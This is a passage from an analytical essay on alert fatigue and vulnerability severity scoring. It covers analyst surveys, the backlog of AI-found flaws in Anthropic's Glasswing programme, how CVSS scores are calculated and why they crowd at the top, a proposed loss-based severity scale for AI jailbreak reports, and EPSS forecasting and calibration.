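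Severity labels influence what analysts look at. In the survey, 47% said they processed alerts by severity rating, while 58% said they went by their knowledge of what was normal on the network. Interviewees respected alarms that combined several sources of evidence, especially if they had written the rules themselves, and distrusted alarms that came without an explanation. Analysts may therefore give less weight to an unexplained "Critical" rating than to a lower one with a sentence of reasoning.

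The interviews also pointed to fear as a cause of score inflation. One engineer said that most analysts at centres that monitor networks for outside customers are afraid not to raise an alarm, so they pass on many alarms to be safe.

The study by Alahmadi and colleagues is limited because they recruited through senior managers, most participants worked in the UK, and all the evidence is what participants said about their own work. It doesn't measure how many attacks analysts missed. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't consider false positives a significant problem. The two studies may disagree partly because an analyst who regards benign triggers as a normal part of the job might not count them as false positives.

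### Surveys by vendors

Many of the figures quoted about alert fatigue come from companies that sell a remedy. *Two in three SOC professionals suffering alert fatigue* (Bushell-Embling, 2021) describes a survey that the security company Trend Micro commissioned in Australia and New Zealand, in which 60% of respondents felt that alerts were overwhelming their team and 43% weren't fully confident that they could prioritise and respond to them. Security Magazine covered a 2022 report on cloud security in which 62% said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover.

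These surveys are reasonable evidence that many analysts are unhappy, but poor evidence about their performance, because how overwhelmed analysts feel may not match how many serious alerts they miss. Some of the numbers are also second-hand. GreyNoise's *Spoiler Alert* states that an analyst wastes 8.4 hours a week on false positives. GreyNoise, which sells a product for reducing false positives, got this figure by averaging a few other reports and admits that it did no study of its own.

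### Studies that measure behaviour

Tariq and colleagues published a 38-page review of the extensive research on alert fatigue in security operations centres in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. But most studies of excessive alerts have relied on interviews and questionnaires, according to *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Yang, Chen and colleagues instead analysed 115 million alerts that an operations centre logged between 2018 and 2022. The centre protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois with more than 17,000 users. Yang (2024) lists 227 reports of true attacks there, going back to 2002. Even if all 227 had happened in the four years covered by the alerts, there would have been about 500,000 alerts for every attack. This isn't a false alarm rate, because one attack can set off many alerts, but it gives a sense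 of how few of the alerts anyone could read.

Medicine has better data on how people respond to alerts, because hospital software records what clinicians do with each one. Ancker and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in the United States, whose alerts included drug warnings and reminders about recommended care. About a quarter of the drug warnings and a third of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a visit, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats.

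More surprisingly, clinicians with more work overall were no less likely to accept alerts, and their response to a newly introduced reminder didn't decline over time. This suggests that people respond less when several alerts arrive together or when they have seen the same one before, rather than simply wearing out. A team can reduce both simultaneous and repeated alerts. However, the study didn't test whether a severity label changes the response, and ignoring an alert is often the right decision, such as when a doctor has already checked the drug interaction it warns about.

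People can miss things because they are rare, even when they look at everything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that much of this effect disappeared when searchers could correct a hasty answer, so some of the misses may have been mistaken responses rather than failures to see the tool.

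If reading reports works the same way, then when too many reports are rated Critical, staff will reach fewer of the urgent ones and be more likely to misjudge those they do reach. But the percentages won't transfer, because judging a picture takes a second or two and a report can take a day. That leaves a lot of time to correct a hasty first impression.

### The Glasswing backlog

AI can now find software flaws much faster than people can check or fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of this work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may quietly patch the flaws they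 find in their own products.

The table shows figures as of 2 November. The first three rows come from Anthropic's dashboard, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The other rows come from a breakdown of the ledger, which is a separate count, in Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

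| | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Candidates confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported, with no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| – fixed | 217 |

The first of two bottlenecks is review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Between late August and early November, reviewers checked 1,368 more candidates while the models found nearly 12,000 new ones. At that pace, reviewers would need more than four years to clear the 31,590 unchecked candidates, even if the models found no new ones.

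The second bottleneck is the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers. If Anthropic had more reviewers, it would send more reports to maintainers, who still haven't fixed the problems in thousands of earlier ones.

The sharpest criticism came from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity called the record "a staggering failure" and noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws that Garrity could trace to Anthropic. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are true positives, given the number of duplicates and withdrawals.

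The fix rate was about 4% among flaws that maintainers knew about, which is low. Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings gives 0.6%, but that total includes candidates that Anthropic hadn't yet reported, which nobody could have fixed. The 94.2% is 6,009 divided by 6,376, so it describes only the candidates that reviewers checked. Duplicates don't contradict it, because two people can find the same real flaw.

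But Garrity has a point about the counting. The number of confirmed flaws had risen by 1,433 since late August, more than the 1,368 new reviews, so Anthropic must have reclassified some earlier findings or changed how it counts them.

The ledger may also be missing fixes. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic's disclosure programme had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws, or about one in eight. Unless most of those patches came within four weeks, maintainers were faster than the ledger suggested. VulnCheck had already noted that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches.

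Anthropic hadn't answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared. A week after Garrity's post, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a change relevant to the backlog, without mentioning the criticism. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days before it makes a High or Critical flaw public and 45 days for other flaws, instead of 90 days for all. Anthropic's reason is that different people increasingly use AI to find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for three months.

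A deadline doesn't give maintainers more time to work on fixes, even though there is good reason to want them sooner. The 5,087 flaws were spread over 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each. A maintainer with eight reports that are all High or Critical will have eight 30-day deadlines, and the severity label won't help them decide which flaw to fix first. Anthropic acknowledges the added pressure, offers a patch or mitigation with each report where it can, and allows more time for flaws that are unusually hard to fix.

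### Removing duplicates

Merging duplicate reports is probably the safest way to reduce the load. Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that repeated alerts are especially harmful to people's attention, and duplicates made up 23% of the Glasswing ledger. Merging wouldn't have saved quite that much work, because Garrity suspects that other people had already found and fixed some of the flaws, which a search of Anthropic's own list wouldn't reveal.

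A developer that merges duplicate reports should still count them. Ten independent reports of the same jailbreak need only one investigation, but if ten honest people found it, attackers probably can too. The main risk of merging is combining reports of two jailbreaks that look alike but need different fixes.

### Ranking alerts instead of flagging them

Both rules in the staffing example sort reports into two groups. A team could instead rank all 400 and work down the list until it runs out of time, so it never has to pick at random.

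*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of ranking security alerts on eight datasets from one company's network and four test environments. It scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one, so a random order would score 50%. Ranking by severity level alone scored 72% on average, and results varied a lot between datasets. A combination of five rules scored 92%. The rules considered severity, how many alerts the same machine or user had set off recently, how many different kinds of alert those included, how rare the type of alert being ranked was, and whether it recurred at regular intervals, as alerts from routine automated tasks tend to.

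A severity label is useful for ranking alerts, but it leaves out a lot that a computer can easily check. For example, an AI developer might rank an account that has set off four different safeguards in a day above an account with a single flag of the same severity. Nobody knows how well this would work for AI misuse, where a patient attacker could spread requests over many accounts.

Even 92% is less impressive when true alerts are rare. With 9,900 false alerts, about 790 would still rank above a true one on average. The paper's tests also measured ranking quality, not analyst fatigue as its title suggests, and no analysts took part.

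### Alert budgets

An alert budget limits how many reports can be labeled urgent in a given period. It is a way to raise the cost rule's threshold for acting when staff are short. The two-analyst team might set a budget of 30 urgent reports a month and keep the rest of its time for unexpected work.

Anthropic similarly agrees on "a sustainable pace" with maintainers before it sends a large number of findings to one project. It hasn't published figures on whether this leads to more fixes. The case for budgets therefore rests mostly on arithmetic like that in the staffing example.

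It seems better to treat the limit on urgent reports as a signal for managers to act than as a strict cap. When urgent reports exceed it, managers have to bring in more people, suspend a feature or openly decide what will wait. A bad month may bring 60 truly urgent reports, and a strict cap would relabel half of them as less urgent when nothing about them had changed. The team should also apply the limit only to priority and leave the severity score alone, because otherwise a jailbreak's recorded severity would depend on how busy the team was that week.

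### Automated first review

The most ambitious remedy is to have an AI system read all the reports first. In the staffing example, suppose it reads the 200 reports that the loose rule flagged, keeps 8 of the 9 urgent ones and rejects 85% of the rest. The two analysts can then fully investigate the remaining 37 or so reports and find 8 urgent ones, compared with 7 under the tight rule. But if the system keeps only 6 of the 9, the analysts will find fewer urgent reports than they would using the tight rule without AI.

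Evidence from practice is mixed. In October Anthropic launched a service that sends a model's findings to maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as an optional fast track for projects that already keep up with verified High and Critical reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 reports from Anthropic by early November, according to Poireault. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment.

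This is one well-examined project, so the model may do better on code that fewer people have checked. But the contrast with the 94.2% for reviewed findings is large enough to suggest that human reviewers were removing many false alarms. Without those reviewers, Stenberg had to remove the false alarms himself. A developer that automates its first review should therefore count the hours everyone spends on a report, including the people it forwards reports to.

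An analyst finds out within a day if an automated reviewer wrongly passes a report, but nobody may ever notice a wrongly rejected one. The team can have people reread a random sample of the rejected reports, but this finds mistakes slowly when urgent reports are rare. If the system rejects 163 reports a month, including one urgent report, an analyst who rereads 10 of them each month will find a mistake about once every 16 months.

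## Building a scale that does not crowd at the top

A limit on urgent reports is hard to keep if the severity scale rates most reports as severe. CVSS has this problem. According to Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, about 40% of the software flaws scored under version 3 are High, another 15% are Critical, and fewer than 4% are Low. As Resilient Cyber notes, Anthropic explicitly modelled its jailbreak scale on CVSS, so an AI scale could easily have the same problem.

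### How version 3.1 computes a score

To score a flaw, an analyst answers eight questions. Four are about how easy it is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, whether the attack needs special preparation, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. Three are about impact: how far an attacker could read data (confidentiality), alter it (integrity) or make the system unavailable (availability). The last, scope, is whether the attack can reach beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. The list of answers is called a vector.

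Each answer stands for a number. When the scope is unchanged, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* defines the score as follows:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal

C, I and A are the three impacts, each set to 0.56 if High, 0.22 if Low and 0 if None. If all three are None, the flaw scores zero. AV, AC, PR and UI represent the attacker's position, the attack's complexity, the privileges required and the user's involvement.

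Take a flaw that an attacker can reach over the network (0.85) and exploit easily (0.77), with no privileges (0.85) and no action by a user (0.85). Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The score then depends on the impacts:

| Impacts | Impact term | Base score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Low | 1.41 | 5.3 | Medium |
| One High | 3.60 | 7.5 | High |
| Two High | 5.18 | 9.1 | Critical |
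| Three High | 5.87 | 9.8 | Critical |

The first High impact adds 3.6 points and the third adds only 0.7. An easily exploited flaw that lets an attacker crash a server therefore scores 7.5, not very far below one that lets the attacker read, change and destroy everything on it. A flaw this easy to exploit can't be rated Low, and 20 of the 26 possible combinations of impacts make it High or Critical. A flaw with three High impacts scores at least 6.0, even if the attacker needs physical access to the machine, administrator privileges, complicated preparation and a user's help.

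Scores crowd at the top partly because real flaws are concentrated in a few vectors. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (Gueye and Mell, 2021) plots the scores of all possible vectors, and these are spread across the range, with most near the middle. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) counted 73,446 flaws that NVD had scored under version 3.1 by January 2021. Of the 2,592 possible vectors, 66 covered 90% of those flaws. The 9.8 vector in the example was the most common, with 9,979 flaws, and the three versions of the 7.5 vector had 8,688 between them. Nearly half of all the flaws scored 7.5, 7.8, 8.8 or 9.8.

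### Higher scores from new versions

Cisco compared version 2 and version 3 scores for the same 3,862 flaws, disclosed between January and October 2016, so the differences come from the scoring method. The average score rose from 6.5 under version 2 to 7.4 under version 3, and 1,077 flaws moved from Low or Medium to High or Critical, which increased the number in those top two levels by 52%.

CVSS version 2 had no Critical level, so every score from 7.0 up was High. *Cleaning the NVD* (2020) used a model to predict version 3 scores for older flaws that had only version 2 scores. Under version 2, 37% of the flaws in the database were High. Under the predicted version 3 scores, 44% were High and others were Critical, and together these two levels made up a majority. Less than 2% were Low.

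The evidence on version 4, released in 2023, is mixed. In *CVSS 3.1 vs CVSS 4.0*, the security vendor Mend.io compares the versions using 81 million alerts from its customers and reports that 63% of alerts were High or Critical under version 4, compared with 53% under version 3.1. Flaws that were already Critical scored almost 10% lower on average, but other flaws rose by at least as much. The two worked examples follow this pattern. The flaw with three High impacts falls from 9.8 to 9.3 under version 4, while the flaw that only crashes a server rises from 7.5 to 8.7, which narrows the gap between them from 2.3 points to 0.6.

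Garrity, in *Critical CVEs, CVSS v4, and the Adoption Gap No One Talks About*, found that a smaller share of flaws were High or Critical under version 4 than under earlier versions, but without one source, the database VulDB, the distribution looked much like that of version 3. VulDB had published 49% of the flaws with version 4 scores, and it consistently recorded no impact on other systems. Mend.io's comparison is better evidence on the method because it scores the same alerts twice, although it counts a flaw in a popular package many times.

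### Worst-case assumptions

Scorers often lack the facts they need. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that its analysts then assume the worst case, so a flaw with no published details scores 10.0. NVD raised one flaw's confidentiality impact from the vendor's rating of Low to High, giving the reason "No limiting factors for confidentiality listed". By the formula, this change alone raises the score from 4.3 to 6.5. For another flaw, NVD lowered the confidentiality impact from Low to None because it found none, and raised the integrity impact from None to Low, which left the score unchanged.

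CVSS also builds a worst-case assumption into the base score. FIRST, the international association of security response teams that owns CVSS, explains in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that scores are calculated as if an attacker has a working exploit unless someone enters other information. According to the guide, only 3% to 5% of published flaws have known exploits. FIRST wants the organisations that use the scores to correct them. In its example, a flaw that starts at 9.3 falls to 8.7 on a system behind a firewall, and to 7.7 if the system also has software that blocks the attack.

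Few organisations make these corrections. Customers told Cisco that they had too many flaws to adjust each score, and that some of them looked only at the severity level. Root Evidence's *CVSS V4 vs V3* attributes the problem to the calculator's design, which produces a base score even if the user enters nothing about threats or the environment. It proposes withholding the score until the user enters some of this information.

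The people who assign the scores may know little about the software. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, complains in *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) that CISA's scorers click through a calculator "having no real clue what the issues are about". The Linux kernel's developers leave the scoring to others, and *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) found that the vectors these outsiders assign to kernel flaws follow a nearly fixed template.

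Leaving the score blank causes the opposite problem, because a team that filters for scores of 7 and above never sees the flaw. Mondoo, another security vendor, reports that 85% of the 5,803 kernel flaws published in 2025 have no CVSS score. It also cites a finding by the software company Sonatype that almost half of the unscored flaws it examined were High or Critical. If that is right, unscored flaws are about as severe as scored ones, and it would be wrong to treat them all as 10.0 or to ignore them.

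### Which flaws get reported

Average scores can also rise or fall because people report different kinds of flaws. Socket attributes much of the growth in 2025 to add-ons for the website software WordPress, for which two companies published over 10,000 flaws. Zafran points to the kernel developers' policy of registering nearly every bug as a security flaw. The Stack counts over 8,000 cross-site scripting flaws in 2025, which let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. These usually score 6.1, which lowers the average without making any other flaw less severe. A single reporter can also change the pattern. For 2014, Gueye and Mell found an unusually large number of flaws that an attacker could exploit only from a neighbouring network, because one organisation had announced more than 800 flaws in phone apps at once.

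Recent figures depend heavily on who is counting:

| Flaws | High | Critical | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2024 | 35.2% | 12.8% | Zafran |
| Published in 2025 | 30% | 7.4% | Zafran |
| Published in 2025, to 24 December | 34.2% | 13.6% | CVEFeed's *CVE Metrics* (2025) |
| Published 1 April to 2 May 2026 | 35.7% | at most 8.7% | SQ Magazine |

CVEFeed lists 6,621 Critical flaws for 2025, while The Stack gives 3,984. The counts probably differ because the two sources choose different scores when a flaw has several. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) found in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* that NVD and the organisations that publish flaws commonly disagree on at least one answer when they score the same flaw.

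Zafran thinks the move to version 4 helped lower the 2025 figures. That can't explain much, since Garrity found that only about a quarter of the flaws published in 2025 had a version 4 score. Missing scores may matter more. According to Mondoo, the share of flaws without a CVSS score grew from 3.3% in January 2025 to 19.6% in December. If Zafran's totals include unscored flaws, that growth would lower the Critical share even with no other change.

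### Whether scores are inflated

The move from version 2 to version 3 clearly raised scores, but the older scores may have been too low. A reader of Cisco's post described a flaw in a network switch that severely affected neighbouring machines but not the switch itself. The flaw scored only about 5 under version 2, and the reader expected version 3 to do better. Showing that scores are too high would require comparing them with the harm that followed, but the public record mostly covers whether attackers exploited a flaw, which is evidence of likelihood, not how much harm followed.

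Scores have shown little sign of a steady upward drift since then. Garrity found that the number of Critical flaws had stayed roughly level for four years while the total grew, so their share fell. According to Socket, the average score in 2025 was stable at 6.60. The average for spring 2026 was 6.52, almost the same as the version 2 average for Cisco's sample ten years earlier, though the mix of flaws has changed so much that the similarity means little.

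Some apparent inflation in scores could come from comparing different sets of flaws. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) lists an average of 6.8 under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3. But the first average covers 647 flaws and the second only 125, so the choice of flaws could account for the whole difference.

The case that scores crowd at the top is therefore much stronger than the case that they are still inflating. Even in the lowest of the 2025 counts, more than a third of flaws are rated High or Critical, far too many for either label to show which flaws to fix first.

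### Arithmetic on ranked categories

*Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), by the designers of SSVC, makes a more basic objection. The answers to CVSS questions are ranked categories. An attack over the network is worse than one that needs access to the machine, but the ranking doesn't show how much worse. CVSS nevertheless assigns numbers to the categories, then multiplies and adds them. As Mell and colleagues summarise the objection, the specification justifies neither the numbers nor the formula, and it amounts to claims like "faster + fastest = 6".

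The numbers assigned to the categories can change which flaw ranks higher. Flaw A is the 7.5 example, which an attacker can use over the network to crash a server. Flaw B has three High impacts, but the attacker needs local access and a basic user account. B scores 7.8 and ranks above A. Local access is worth 0.55 in the formula, and the specification gives no reason to prefer that value. If it were worth 0.45 instead, the access categories would still be in the same order, but B would score 7.4 and rank below A.

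The constants came from fitting a formula to experts' judgements. Members of the FIRST group that maintains CVSS rated a set of real flaws on a five-level scale, then hired mathematicians to find a formula that would put each flaw in about the right range. Carnegie Mellon University's slides *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) describe the method as "Experts score and rank severity then create math to fit". The formula for flaws with a changed scope includes a term raised to the 15th power.

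Mell and colleagues defended the result. The colleagues included several CVSS maintainers and, more surprisingly, Jonathan Spring, the lead author of the objection. They asked 12 experts from the maintainers' group to compare the 66 most common vectors in pairs, and used a voting method to combine the answers into one ranking. They then looked for the scores closest to CVSS that fitted this ranking. CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, and 65 of the 66 vectors were in the right level.

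They conceded that such arithmetic is invalid in most cases, but argued that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws. This is a good answer to the charge that the formula is arbitrary, but a weaker answer to whether the scores are right, because the experts belonged to the group whose opinions the formula was built to reproduce. The test also left out the less common vectors and measured CVSS's distance from whichever consistent set of scores favoured it most. If the scores are good only for ranking, an average score means little, so counts of flaws that changed severity level are safer evidence of inflation than the rise in Cisco's average from 6.5 to 7.4.

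CVSS version 4 dropped the formula. FIRST (2023) sorted the possible vectors into groups, had experts compare the groups, and used the resulting order to set the scores. According to CERT/CC, the user combines six intermediate ratings into a code and looks up the score for that code in a table. Basing the ranking directly on expert judgement meets much of the objection. But the output is still a number with a decimal place, and Root Evidence counted only 63 different scores that version 4 can produce, compared with 84 for version 3. CERT/CC would rather have no numbers, and its design goals for SSVC include using qualitative inputs and outputs and avoiding any unjustified shift to calculation.

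### Rules for an AI scale

An AI scale could avoid some of these problems by tying each level to an amount of harm. CVSS rates confidentiality impact as High when a component loses all its secrets, whether those are canteen menus or patient records. The invented example below instead rates a flaw by the loss that would follow if someone exploited it. It counts a death as $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use when they weigh the cost of safety rules.

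| Level | Loss | Deaths with the same value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $10,000 | None | A shop's chatbot promises refunds it shouldn't |
| Low | $10,000 to $1 million | None | A chatbot reveals the addresses of 500 customers |
| Medium | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 10 | An agent deletes a hospital's appointment records |
| High | $100 million to $10 billion | 10 to 1,000 | A model helps attackers poison a town's water |
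| Critical | Over $10 billion | Over 1,000 | A model helps attackers start an epidemic |

One scorer of the chemical-weapon jailbreak that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI might imagine an attack that kills 50 people and choose High, while another might imagine 2,000 deaths and choose Critical. The scale doesn't settle which is right, but it lets them see that they disagree about the number of deaths and not about the meaning of "severe". The scale also puts a price on a death, which many people will object to. Writing separate anchors for deaths and money wouldn't avoid this, because they would still have to decide how many deaths and how large a loss belong in the same level.

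The levels in the table rise by factors of 100 because estimates of harm are uncertain. If losses are spread evenly within a level on a logarithmic scale, a scorer whose estimate is three times too high will choose the wrong level about a quarter of the time. With tenfold steps, the scorer would be wrong about half the time. However, wider steps crowd more incidents into the lowest level. If incidents with ten times the loss are a tenth as common, tenfold steps would put about 900 of 1,000 incidents in the lowest level, 90 in the next, nine in the next and one above that. Hundredfold steps would put 990 in the lowest level. A developer that receives mostly minor reports might therefore want finer steps there.

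Levels based on powers of ten can also be added meaningfully, because adding exponents multiplies the quantities they represent. If a leak costs 10,000 (10⁴) people about $100 (10²) each, the levels add up to 4 + 2 = 6, and the total loss is about 10⁶ dollars, or $1 million. Adding a CVSS impact score to a CVSS exploitability score has no such interpretation.

However the levels are spaced, scores will crowd at the top if scorers always imagine the worst possible use. Almost any jailbreak that touches on biology could contribute to an epidemic in some scenario, so all of these reports would be Critical. Scorers have to estimate the harm that each finding adds, which is much harder than looking up a score in a table.

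Missing facts need their own entry. For the flaw whose confidentiality impact NVD raised, a scorer could have written "4.3 to 6.5, confidentiality impact unknown" instead of 6.5. Readers would then know that one fact could move the score by about two points, and could decide whether to find it out. A report with no usable details would be scored "unknown" instead of 10.0. But the kernel flaws show that marking something "unknown" isn't enough if nobody follows up. Each unknown should go to a named person with a deadline, which should be soon if the range reaches Critical. This takes staff time, and reporters might leave out details to get a faster review, so the developer should also be able to close a report if the sender doesn't answer questions.

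Publishing the components with the level lets readers distinguish reports that have the same score. Of the 8,688 flaws with the 7.5 vectors, 3,834 only make a system unavailable, 3,228 only expose data and 1,626 only let an attacker alter data. A bank and a news site would rank these differently, and they can because NVD publishes the vectors. An AI developer could likewise record how many people a harm would affect separately from how badly it would affect each of them. The scorer could then correct one component when a new fact arrives, without redoing the rest. Experience with CVSS suggests that many readers will look only at the label, so it still has to be reasonable by itself.

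Finally, scorers should be able to lower scores. CVSS base scores assume a working exploit, which most flaws never have, so most scores should fall once someone checks for one. Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale lets scorers adjust a level only upwards. Suppose a team reviews 100 correctly rated Medium reports four times, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly raising a given report's score. If nobody can lower a score, about 19 of the 100 will end up too high. But if reductions are allowed, a developer under commercial pressure may lower a Critical report to High without good reason. To guard against this, the developer could require a written reason and a second person's approval for each reduction, and keep the old score on record so that outsiders can see what changed.

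## Estimating how likely harm is

CVSS base scores assume a working exploit, so they don't measure how likely an attack is. EPSS is the main public tool for estimating this for software flaws. Anthropic has recommended it to teams preparing for a surge of AI-discovered flaws, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here*, a post by Empirical Security, the company that builds EPSS. Jailbreaks have no equivalent yet, but the way EPSS works suggests how much data one would need.

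### How EPSS produces a forecast

EPSS starts from records of attacks. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jay Jacobs and colleagues explain that version 3 used records from four organisations that run intrusion detectors and decoy machines around the world. These sensors log any attempt to exploit a known flaw, even if the attempt fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. The records are then reduced to whether the sensors logged any attempt against each flaw on each day. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the answer was yes 6.4 million times, covering 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all those published.

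The model then needs facts that might predict attacks, and version 3 used 1,477 for every flaw. More than 1,000 record whose product is affected. The rest include the type of flaw, its CVSS answers, its age, how often people mention it on Twitter, whether hacking tools can scan for it, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. As a group, the facts about published exploit code influenced the scores most.

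The model is a series of 65 decision trees. The first tree makes a rough estimate from facts such as whether exploit code is public. Each later tree corrects some of the errors of the trees before it, and the model converts their combined output into a probability. Jacobs and colleagues trained the final model on data up to the end of October 2022, used it to score every flaw as of 1 December, and compared the scores with the attacks that sensors logged over the next 30 days.

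The first version of EPSS, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, forecast attacks over the 12 months after a flaw became public. The window is now 30 days because most organisations decide what to patch about a month at a time. Scores change daily because the inputs do. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of a flaw published on 19 December 2025, whose EPSS score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% by 30 days after. CISA added the flaw to KEV in March.

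### How EPSS compares with CVSS

In 2014, before EPSS existed, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested how well CVSS scores predicted which flaws attackers would exploit. They used the case-control method that medical researchers had used to link smoking to lung cancer. They compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that attackers hadn't, and checked whether high scores were more common in the first group. They concluded that fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. A published demonstration that a flaw could be exploited was a better guide, and an exploit for sale on a black market was better still.

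The figures from December 2022 are a little kinder to CVSS. Effort here means the share of all published flaws that a rule tells an organisation to fix:

| Rule | Effort | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or higher | 58.1% | about 6% | 82.1% |
| EPSS 8.8% or higher | 7.3% | about 46% | 82% |
| CVSS 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| EPSS, same effort | about 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |
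| EPSS 36% or higher | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| Listed in KEV | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |

(The two approximate precisions follow from the paper's count of almost 8,000 flaws that attackers tried to exploit that month.) An organisation that picked 15% of flaws at random would find about 15% of the attacked ones, while picking the same share by CVSS score found 33.5%. High CVSS scores therefore help somewhat to predict attacks, but EPSS reached the same recall as the "7.0 or higher" rule with an eighth of the work.

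Part of this success probably comes from old flaws that attackers keep trying to exploit. About 8,000 flaws were attacked in December 2022, equal to about two-thirds of the number attacked in the previous six and a half years. It is much easier to predict that attacks on a long-popular flaw will continue than to predict which new flaws attackers will start exploiting.

Version 3 became slightly less accurate over the next two years, and version 4 replaced it in March 2025. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the new version added records of malware, attacks detected on individual computers, and mentions of flaws on hundreds of websites. By then sensors were logging attempts to exploit around 12,000 flaws a month. The comparison with CVSS hardly changed. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher took 50.7% effort at 6% precision, while EPSS achieved about the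 same recall with 6% effort at 47% precision.

EPSS version 5 went live on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security reports that it scores 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Version 3 scored 0.779 in 2022 on what looks like the same scale, but that result isn't directly comparable, because the score also depends on how many flaws attackers try to exploit and on what the sensors can detect, and both have changed since then.

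### Measuring calibration

All of these figures measure how well a model ranks or flags flaws. An organisation that wants to weigh the cost of acting against the expected loss also needs accurate probabilities. Suppose a model ranked every flaw correctly but gave each one a tenth of its true probability. Its precision and recall at a given effort would be perfect, but a team that used it to investigate anything above 0.2% would ignore many flaws it should investigate.

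The usual way to check calibration is to sort forecasts into groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each group with how often the event happened. *ForeCal* (2024) describes how to plot the results as a reliability diagram, where perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If attackers exploited 30% of the flaws in a group with an average forecast of 15%, the forecasts in that group were too low.

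The Brier score puts forecasting errors into one number:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to flaw i, and oᵢ is 1 if attackers exploited it and 0 if they didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives ten flaws a 10% chance and ten others a 60% chance, and attackers exploit one of the first group and six of the second. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The first group contributes 1 × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9 and the second contributes 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6² = 2.4, so the Brier score is 3.3 / 20 = 0.165.

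A second forecaster gives each of the 20 flaws a 35% chance of being exploited. This forecast is also calibrated, because attackers exploited seven of the 20, but its Brier score is worse, at about 0.228. The score depends on how well a forecaster tells flaws apart as well as on calibration.

Calibrated forecasts can still be useless for deciding which flaws to prioritize. Suppose attackers exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, or 1.4%. A forecaster who gives every flaw a 1.4% chance is calibrated on average, but a team using these forecasts to choose 2,000 flaws would be choosing at random and would find about 28 of the exploited ones. Another forecaster might give 2,000 flaws a 50% chance and the rest about 0.4%. If these forecasts are also calibrated, a team that chooses those 2,000 flaws would find about 1,000 exploited ones.

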